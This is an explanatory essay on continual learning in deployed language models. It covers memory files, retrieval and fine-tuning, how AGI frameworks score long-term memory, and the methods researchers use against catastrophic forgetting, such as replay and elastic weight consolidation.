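# Continual learning after deployment: what it requires and whether general intelligence needs it

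## How a deployed language model remembers

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system that comes from its experience in use. People do something like it all the time. After six months, an employee knows things about the firm that no one wrote down. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do much less of it, because their developers finish training them before customers start using the product. Some researchers regard this as the main gap between today's models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is broadly an AI with the range and level of human mental abilities, though definitions differ. Others expect longer inputs and better notes to fill the gap without further training. The two groups mostly agree on the mechanics.

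### Training, release and the session

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes the usual sequence. The weights begin as random numbers. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. Further training, often with ratings from human judges, steers the model towards acceptable behaviour. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model.

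Deployment is the period in which a trained model is in use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. The model's weights normally don't change during this period. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, the remark has no effect on the weights, though the company may keep it for a later round of training. Freezing the weights also protects the model. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback immediately updated the weights, hostile users could easily make the model racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erode its original training.

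The content of the context window changes from one message to the next. This window is the text and other input a model can take into account at one time. The developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and any attached files all have to fit in it. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, and several models take in a million or more.

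Models adapt quickly within that window. A model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar notation or house style will usually continue in the same way, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described writing essays with a model, passage by passage. Its first suggestions would be bad, but they improved to good ones after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model his version. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his taste.

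### What is left on Tuesday

Suppose a firm's finance team uses an assistant built on such a model. On Monday an analyst asks for the monthly report and gets figures in millions of dollars, with the commentary at the end. She tells the assistant to use thousands of euros, show losses in brackets and put the commentary first, because the parent company's software rejects anything else. The assistant redoes the report correctly and gets the next two right. On Tuesday she opens a new session, asks for another report, and gets figures in dollars again. The model's weights have not changed since Monday morning, and the new context window does not contain her corrections.

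She could have left Monday's session open. The correction would then still be in the window, word for word, along with her reason for it. But a long context takes up a lot of memory. For each token in its context, a model stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows with the length of the context. Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. At that rate, a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 41 gigabytes. Engineers can shrink the cache, but a session that runs for days will eventually fill any window now available.

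When the context window is full, products use compaction, in which the model summarizes the session so far and continues from the summary, losing some details. In 2025 Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary had left out the reason for it. In the finance team's case, the summary might keep "thousands of euros" but leave out the parent company's software. The assistant then couldn't tell whether the rule also covers a slide for the firm's own managers.

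Most products also keep external memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the model that software reads back into the context window. The simplest kind is a memory file. Coding agents load one, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude condense past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it into each new conversation. With the analyst's three rules in such a file, Tuesday's report should be correct, but the model will go back to using dollars if the file is deleted.

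A model can also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on this kind of memory, gives the example of Kimi K2.5, which tends to treat notes at the start of its context window as important even when they are irrelevant to the request. An assistant with that habit might put euros and brackets into a lunch invitation. According to the post, newer models handle their notes better.

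A memory file goes into the window whole every time, which becomes impractical once there are thousands of notes. With retrieval, software keeps the notes or old conversations in a database, searches it for passages that look relevant to the current request, and adds only those to the window. Researchers at Meta introduced the technique in 2020 under the name retrieval-augmented generation, and a chatbot's web search works in much the same way. Monday's correction can then affect Tuesday's answer only if the search finds it. The request "Write the monthly report" will probably bring it up, but "Pull something together for Thursday's board meeting" may not, in which case the correction has no effect.

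Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training the finished model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The firm would gather its past reports, pair each one with a request, run a training job and put the new weights into service. If the training worked, nobody would need to mention the format on Tuesday, and no note would take up room in the context window. A cheaper version keeps the main model fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. One such adapter needs about as much memory as a short phone video.

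This is hard partly because, as Patel stresses, weight updates need far more examples than in-context learning does, so the analyst's single correction would have little effect. Training on something new can also make the network worse at what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Besides weights and notes, an assistant has a scaffold and tools. The scaffold is the program that controls when the model runs and what happens to its output, and tools are functions the model can use, such as a search engine or a calculator. Someone on the finance team, or the assistant itself if it can write code, could add a script that puts every report into the right format before anyone sees it. Tuesday's report would then be correct even though the model had written it in dollars.

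### The comparison with amnesia

Writers often compare a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new lasting memories. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the weights to the old memories and the context window to the present moment, with no pathway from the context window to the weights. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot remember them.

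The comparison describes Tuesday morning well if the model has no notes, but it misleads about how much notes can do. A patient reads a notebook at human speed and can hold only a little of it in mind, while a model can take in a book's worth of notes at the start of a session and use any line of them, though not always reliably. As the same essay observes, coding agents with such aids already keep track of a long job far better than a person with the condition could, so the comparison doesn't show how much a frozen model can get done.

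### Two definitions of continual learning

Did the assistant with the memory file learn anything on Monday? The answer turns on which of two definitions one has in mind.

On the broader definition, a system is a continual learner if its weights, context window, memory bank, scaffold or tools are persistently updated during deployment. Whether a system meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns is a matter of degree and depends on factors such as how much experience it needs and whether its older abilities suffer. How long an update must last to count as persistent depends on the task. A session that stays open throughout a three-month project lasts long enough for that project, even if everything in it then disappears.

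It also matters who works out the rule and records it. If the analyst types the rule into the memory file herself, the system has changed, but mostly through her effort, which is slow and scarce. If the assistant works out after two rejected reports that the format is the problem, and adds the note unprompted, that is a much better example of learning. If she tells the assistant to write the rule down, the case falls somewhere in between.

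The narrower definition counts only changes to the weights as learning. Patel describes continual learning as "the model's weights getting updated from deployment". Transformer leans the same way, describing learning, at its core, as what happens when a model updates its weights. This definition is attractive because notes seem poorly suited to passing on skill. In his 2025 essay Patel imagined a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the next student has to play from written instructions about what went wrong. In this scenario, refining the instructions would never produce a saxophonist. But it seems better not to settle by definition what notes can achieve. It is clearer to use "continual learning" for the broad sense and "weight updates" for the narrow one.

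Whether today's products already learn depends on how continual learning is defined. The broad definition counts ChatGPT's memory and a coding agent's CLAUDE.md file as a limited kind of continual learning, though how far that kind can go is an open question, while the narrow definition doesn't count them as learning at all. The definition also affects whether a forecast comes true. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Good enough memory files could make that true under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

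### New releases of a model

Developers do change a model's weights after deployment, by replacing the model with a new one. Suppose Anthropic collected successful sessions from Claude Code and trained each month's new model on them. The post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers this case and argues that such retraining is not continual learning. It distinguishes a world model (general knowledge of how things work) from a world state (what has happened so far in this particular job). Monthly retraining improves the world model, but the world state exists only in the key-value cache and is lost when the session ends. The finance team would get an assistant that was better at financial reports in general but still knew nothing about the parent company's software. Nobody would want that rule in the shared weights anyway, because other firms use them too.

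The distinction becomes less clear as the interval between retrainings shrinks. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on what users do with the model's output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for regressions and deploys it. Each round takes about five hours. In a live comparison of versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

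Those numbers are modest and come from the company itself, but the process does fit the narrow definition as worded, because the weights change in response to what happens in deployment. It still would not help the analyst. Her correction would be a tiny fraction of those billions of tokens, and everyone would get the same updated model. How often a developer updates the weights therefore matters less here than whether each user's copy learns from that user's experience.

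### Whether any product updates weights for each user

As of 26 June 2026, no leading developer was publicly known to have models that learn different kinds of things for different users. Patel wrote that day that this had not yet happened, at least not that anyone had seen. He is an outside observer, and a company could be doing it unannounced. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reached the same conclusion earlier in the year, and in March Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were still exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

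Smaller companies have gone further. Engram, a start-up that launched in June 2026, promises each customer its own memory inside the model, and claims to match or beat leading models while using 1–10% of the tokens. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, described the method in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Engram. They train a model for each team on the team's documents and conversations with the assistant, largely using adapters. This requires direct access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to work with. Lin expects this training to come together with other tools, including notes and long prompts. Engram's work on Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

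A firm can also fine-tune a model itself. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a service that lets customers train open-weight models on their own data, either in full or with LoRA. Somebody still has to choose the data and start the training run, so the model does not automatically learn from the analyst's remark on Monday.

One research result comes closer to a model that changes itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not carry over from one session to the next.

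## How frameworks of cognitive abilities score memory and learning

A definition can settle whether a memory file counts as learning, but it doesn't measure how far a model falls short of a person. Several groups have tried to measure that with methods from the study of human intelligence. They list human mental abilities, test an AI system on each, and compare the results with what people can do. This could show whether the analyst's trouble on Tuesday morning comes from a weakness in only one of ten abilities or from one that also undermines the other nine.

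### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which takes its name from three psychologists and sums up about a century of research on test scores. Its main tool is factor analysis. Suppose a few thousand people take twenty tests. Those who know many words also tend to know many facts, and those who are good at number series tend to be good at visual puzzles. The link between words and puzzles is weaker. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern. In the simplest case there is one factor, and a person's score on a test is

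score = λF + e

Here F is the person's standing on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and e covers everything specific to that test. If all scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation between two such tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Researchers measure the correlations and estimate the loadings from them. They then look at which tests load on the same factor and name the factor accordingly, for example fluid reasoning or visual processing.

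People who do well on one of these broad abilities tend to do well on the others, so a second round of the analysis yields a general factor, known as g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

McGrew's list had a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval. Later versions of the theory divide it in two. Learning efficiency is how well a person takes in new information and keeps it. A psychologist might test it by teaching someone pairs of unrelated words and asking for them after a delay. Retrieval fluency is how easily a person recalls what is already in memory, such as when naming as many round objects as possible in a minute. Language models can list hundreds of round objects from what they learned in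 training, but their weights keep nothing from the session in which they do so. The division matters for these models because, in a single score, good retrieval would partly make up for the missing storage.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in machines made little reference to this research. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, connects the two. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and it turns ten abilities from CHC theory into tests for AI, leaving out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. The weights are equal because nobody knows how much each ability matters in a machine.

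The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
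| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, while the storage score stayed at zero. Four of the ten points for storage go to associative memory, the ability to link previously unrelated things. In one task, the system meets several invented people and must identify the botanist among them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Other tasks require it to match names to voices or faces, follow a user's preferences without a reminder, or carry out a procedure that someone taught it a week earlier. One sample request, to format the balance sheet to match the new standard discussed this week, is nearly the same as the analyst's.

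Meaningful memory is worth three points. For example, the system might read a 3,000-word story and later answer questions about the plot, or summarize a conversation with the user from a week earlier. The last three points are for verbatim memory, such as reproducing a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram exactly. All these tests must take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off, so that the system can't reread the material.

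The framework gives very little weight to learning within a session. Under on-the-spot reasoning, it assigns one point to the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. GPT-5 got no credit for that either.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their main example is the context window, which they count as working memory. When a programmer loads an entire codebase into it, the assistant seems to know the project. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context. Their other example is retrieval from a database or the web, which helps a model that misremembers facts but, in their view, conceals the lack of a memory that grows with experience.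 A large part of the dispute over notes and weights is whether a contortion that works well enough is still a defect.

### Whether zero was fair

GPT-5's score of zero in 2025 looks odd, because ChatGPT had offered a memory feature since 2024 and some of the sample tasks test exactly what such a feature does. In one, the user asks the system to use the Oxford comma in everything, and a week later the tester checks whether it still does. In another, the user reports a new weight and later asks for a body mass index.

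The rules don't make fully clear whether a product's memory feature counts as an external tool or as part of the system. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the framework, notes that the paper gives little detail on how each ability was scored. Zero seems right for GPT-5 on its own but a little harsh for ChatGPT. With memory switched on, ChatGPT could plausibly have earned the point for personal preferences, and perhaps those for recalling past conversations or a phone number. It would probably still have failed with faces, voices, films and diagrams, because its memory consisted of text. Two or three points would have raised the total to 59% or 60%.

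No one has published a full scoring of a system later than GPT-5. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relies on their 2025 scores. The closest thing to an update is Todd's informal guess in a 2026 post, *Do we already have AGI?*. He expects that GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness, or scaffold, would do better, "especially for memory", but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. The published zero is for a model from August 2025, and today's assistants might earn several of those points through their notes.

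It is unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues would want to give full marks for long-term memory to a system that relies on notes. Their example of proper long-term memory is a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and they don't regard retrieval as a substitute. But their tests measure behaviour, so if a system passed all of them using its notes, and the notes counted as part of the system, it would have to score ten out of ten under the framework.

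### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, accept that consequence from the start. They assess what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Their list also has ten entries, called faculties, and draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Eight are basic, including perception, attention and reasoning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

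Learning and memory are separate faculties: learning is acquiring new knowledge or skills, and memory is retaining them. If the analyst corrects the currency from dollars to euros and the next report is still in dollars, the assistant has failed to learn, whereas if it uses euros for a week and then goes back to dollars, it has failed to remember. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, including learning from reward and punishment, from watching others and from practice. Under memory they include remembering to do something at the right time and forgetting, meaning discarding what is out of date. An assistant that kept using euros after the firm had returned to dollars would do badly on forgetting.

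The framework omits the human division between short-term and long-term memory, on the grounds that this division describes how brains work and may not apply to machines. Its tests of memory instead measure how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. According to a footnote on continual learning, a truly robust and adaptive system should be able to learn new things and retain them over time. None of the framework's six definitions of learning specifies how long a system must retain what it learns, so the tests of memory have to cover retention.

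Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools and modules. Companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, and results for a bare model wouldn't show how the product performs in use. The analyst's assistant would therefore take the test with its memory file. They admit that this approach makes the same model look more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. A system that searches the web for historical dates, for example, is no longer showing that it remembers them. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools, which would mean notebooks if the assistant has a memory file.

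The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's result for each faculty is the share of those adults it outperforms. The ten results form a cognitive profile and are not combined into a total. The paper so far includes only invented profiles, for illustration, partly because good tests are missing. Burnell and colleagues name learning as one of the areas with large gaps in testing. Google's post about the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for learning and four other poorly covered abilities, with results due on 1 June 2026.

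### What an average hides

When a framework adds its scores together, the total can hide a zero in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, and would then have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a total in which nine strong abilities make up for a failed one.

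Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with averages that are less forgiving. The ordinary arithmetic mean adds ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so one zero reduces the result to zero. Both belong to a family of averages with the formula

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati's preferred measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-5 drops from 58% (he has it one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

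Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The standard formula would give zero because one of GPT-5's scores is zero, but Fourati replaces that score with a floor of one millionth of the maximum score. The 16% depends heavily on this arbitrary choice. With the scores in the table above, a floor of one billionth gives about 8% and a floor of one hundredth gives about 39%, so the 16% does not measure anything in GPT-5.

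Excluding storage, the other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so they are not very uneven, and the storage score causes nearly all of the collapse in the geometric mean. If GPT-5 had earned three of the ten points for storage, its total would have risen only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would have risen to about 54%. The total would therefore barely reflect the first real progress on lasting memory.

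It is harder to say how severe the penalty should be. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes multiplying a system's overall score by a factor based on its lowest score divided by its median score, which can reduce the result to zero if one ability is at zero. Fourati justifies strictness partly on the grounds that human abilities tend to rise and fall together. But a correlation across people doesn't show that weakness in one ability limits another inside a machine, and GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no storage. He also notes that 24% is near GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test (10% to 18%), and that 7% is near GPT-4's result on a different test, but two matches on two different tests are weak support. Fourati also says that no single number can capture general intelligence.

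The averaging problem also becomes smaller near the top of the scale. Since AGI means 100%, a system with no storage cannot qualify. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for storage even if it were perfect at everything else. The total is therefore misleading mainly at lower scores, where 57% can suggest that a little over half the work is done.

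### Tests of hours and jobs of months

The longest delay in the storage tasks is about a week. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* suggests similar delays, testing recall of new facts one day and seven days after they are presented, with and without tools. An employee, by contrast, gets to know a firm over months. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for tests that follow a system over long interactions in changing conditions and check, among other things, whether its beliefs stay consistent as they change. Such tests would be slow and expensive, and a six-month test of a commercial model might well end after its developer had replaced the model.

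Longer delays alone wouldn't be enough, because most of the storage tasks require the system to recall what it was given. Even the procedure task supplies the steps in advance. None requires the system to get better at something through practice, which is much of how a new employee learns. The post *Continual Learning* makes this distinction, arguing that a system that reads and writes facts in an external store might do well on long-term storage as CHC theory understands it, but that continual learning also means refining what one knows and applying it to new tasks. Burnell and colleagues do include learning through practice in their taxonomy, but a test for it is missing.

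### Abilities that nearly everyone has

A list of abilities drawn from human test scores might undervalue lasting learning for a more basic reason, which is that factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone gets the same score on a test, the scores have no variance, their correlation with any other test is undefined, and the test can't contribute to a factor. Nearly every healthy adult remembers the previous day at work, so a question about it would not help an intelligence test distinguish between them. Psychologists measure how efficiently people learn word pairs because people differ in that, but they can take for granted that people are able to keep learning for years.

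*Continual Learning* points out that CHC theory maps how test scores vary together and doesn't explain why the abilities arise or how they interact. Applying this point to lasting learning is an inference, and a limited one, because CHC theory does include learning efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues also give storage as many points as mathematics, and they don't take their weights from human correlations, which they say need not hold for AI. The objection is therefore more about the content of the storage tests than about whether storage is on the list. One could still argue that 10% is too little for an ability on which people's other abilities depend, but the right figure can't be derived from human data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly cautions that a test's success with people doesn't establish that an adapted version measures the same thing in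 a machine, or that the conditions for memory and tools are comparable.

### Passing a memory test with a long context

Requiring a new session is meant to stop a model from passing a memory test by rereading the conversation. A product can get round this by copying old conversations into the new context window. Someone who talked for 48 hours without a break, at 150 words a minute, would produce about 430,000 words, or under 600,000 tokens, which the largest context windows can hold. On text-only tasks, a system with a long enough context window and software that copies earlier text into it might therefore pass after "48 hours' worth of experiences". Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion. The DeepMind framework would count it as memory, as long as the software came with the system.

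LongMemEval, a widely used test of memory in chat assistants, has the same weakness. The system takes in a history of conversations and later answers questions about them. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes it as a test of recalling facts across long context windows, and reports that memory products score between 68% and 85%. Every answer is something a person said in the history. An assistant could therefore do well by finding the analyst's three rules, even if it did not understand her well enough to guess how she would want a slide for the firm's own managers.

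The people behind these frameworks recognized the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott say it is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering can probably close the others. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. On this reading, the lists of abilities are sound, and the faults are in the tests and the totals, which are easier to fix. Developers could report profiles, and testers could use longer delays and tasks that reward practice. But a profile depends on the test behind each score. If a test of fact recall were used to measure storage, the zero could become a high score without the assistant getting any better at the analyst's job.

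## Learning new things without losing old ones

To get better at the analyst's job, the assistant would have to do several things at once. It has to retain what it learned on Monday and stay plastic, meaning able to keep learning, because there will be another rule in March and another in May. It has to learn from few examples, since the analyst will correct the same mistake only two or three times. It should generalize, so that it applies the rule about euros to the quarterly report but not to a lunch invitation. It has to drop that rule when the firm goes back to dollars. All of this depends on the assistant getting some usable sign, during ordinary work, of what went right and what went wrong.

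A memory file can retain a rule after a single correction. When a model learns by updating its weights, however, every requirement of continual learning is hard to meet, and two of them, learning new things and retaining old ones, conflict. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* that a static system forgets nothing but can't adapt, while a system that concentrates on adapting may lose what it knew.

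### Forgetting with two weights

A model with only two weights already has the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. In task B the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 0. Training uses gradient descent, as in a large network. It compares the output with the correct one, then nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here each weight changes in proportion to its own input, so a weight whose input is 0 doesn't change.

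Both weights start at 0. Training on A raises the first to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, giving (1, 0). The model is then trained on B, with no further examples of A. Its output for B is 1 but should be 0. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training lowers both weights by the same amount until they sum to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

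The network could have done both tasks, since weights of (1, −1) give 1 on A and 0 on B. But every pair of weights that sums to zero works equally well for B, and training on B by gradient descent stopped at the nearest such pair. Larger networks forget for the same reason. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that the weights that matter for task A change to suit task B.

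Replay, which means training on old examples alongside new ones, gets the model to the better solution. A turn on A raises the first weight back to 1, moving the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5). A turn on B then lowers both weights by 0.25, to (0.75, −0.75). Another turn on A and then one on B give (0.875, −0.875). The error on A that remains after each turn on B halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and the weights approach (1, −1).

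The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found catastrophic forgetting in a neural network in 1989. They taught it 17 sums that add one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9), then taught it to add two. The network soon lost the first sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts this with an older experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually.

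People can also lose old skills when they learn new ones. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that volunteers who learned two movement tasks in succession showed catastrophic interference under some conditions but not others. It suggests that a motor skill becomes more lasting during a period of consolidation. So the human advantage may come more from some process that protects a memory after a while than from never overwriting anything.

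### Measuring what is lost

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, argued that most experiments in the field were too easy and reported too little. Typically, a network learned a few tasks, going over many examples of each several times, and researchers reported only a single average at the end. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wanted many tasks with few examples of each, and each example seen only once, which they considered closer to how people learn. They also proposed measures that separate learning from forgetting.

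Let R(i, j) be the system's accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

average accuracy = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

backward transfer = the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over tasks 1 to T − 1

The last task drops out of backward transfer because nothing has come after it yet. A system that learns three tasks in turn might score as follows:

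| Task | Accuracy when learned | Accuracy at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | – |

The average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.737, and the backward transfer is (−0.30 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.215. A large negative backward transfer like this indicates catastrophic forgetting. Backward transfer can also be positive if learning a later task improves performance on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add forward transfer, which is how much better the system does than an untrained network on a task it hasn't yet trained on.

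Average accuracy alone can mislead because it combines how well a system learns with how much it forgets. A system that scored 0.74 on every task right after learning it and forgot nothing would have practically the same average accuracy as the system in the table, which learns the tasks better but retains them poorly. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) therefore also reports learning accuracy, the average of the scores right after each task, which would be 0.88 for the system in the table and 0.74 for the other. The slight decline in the table from 0.90 right after task 1 to 0.86 right after task 3 could be an early sign of lost plasticity, or task 3 may be harder.

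These measures all penalize deliberate forgetting, because they keep scoring old tasks against the original answers. If the firm returns to dollars and the assistant correctly adjusts, it will fail last month's test on euros and its backward transfer will get worse. Someone has to retire the old test, which is easy in a laboratory but much harder when nobody has a full list of what the assistant has learned.

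### Replay and its costs

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues write in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) that replay became the dominant remedy for forgetting because it works. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested a related method that keeps a few examples from each old task and, before every weight update, checks whether the update would raise the error on them. If it would, the method uses the closest update that wouldn't. In the two-weight model, this would keep the first weight almost at 1 and let the second fall to −1.

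They tried it on 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network that trained on the tasks one after another, going over each once, ended with an average accuracy of 53%. With five passes over each task, its accuracy fell to 43%, because every extra pass on a new task did more damage to the old ones. A network that used the stored examples scored 86% with one pass and 89% with five. Networks that saw the data from all the tasks in shuffled order, and so never faced the problem, scored 83% and 89%.

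Replay requires storage for old examples. In a harder test with photographs, average accuracy was 49% with room for 200 old examples and 65% with room for 5,120. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks, which makes replay impractical when there are very many. Replay also slows training because the old examples go through the network again. On the rotated digits, training took 135 seconds with replay instead of 11.

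Full replay means replacing the old network with a new one trained on old and new data together. For a long time this was the usual way to add a substantial amount of new data, though for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars. Transformer lists a milder version, mixing old information in with the new, among the workarounds AI companies rely on. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model usually can't do even this, because it doesn't have the original training data. Pseudo-rehearsal avoids the need for that data by having an older copy of the model generate imitations of past examples, though the imitations can only be as good as that copy.

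### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to do without the old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes it harder to change the weights on which old tasks depend. When the network has learned task A and moves on to task B, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how much performance on task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the second term to a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

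In the two-weight model this works perfectly. Task A depends only on the first weight, because the second input is 0, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Training on B then keeps the first weight at 1 and lowers the second to −1. If the penalty were equally strong on both weights, with λ at 1 and half the squared error as the loss on B, training would end at (0.67, −0.33). The output would be 0.67 on A instead of 1, and 0.33 on B instead of 0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues got a similar result with real networks, where an equal penalty on all weights reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the new task.

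If the model learns B before A, however, EWC fails too. The model starts with weights of (0, 0), which already solve B. B depends on both weights, so both get a spring that pulls towards 0. Training on A with λ at 1 then ends at (0.5, 0), which gives 0.5 on both tasks. B only needs the two weights to cancel out, so (1, −1) would also solve it, but a penalty that treats each weight separately can't express that. Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat the weights as independent to reduce computation, and they call the resulting estimate of importance a significant weakness.

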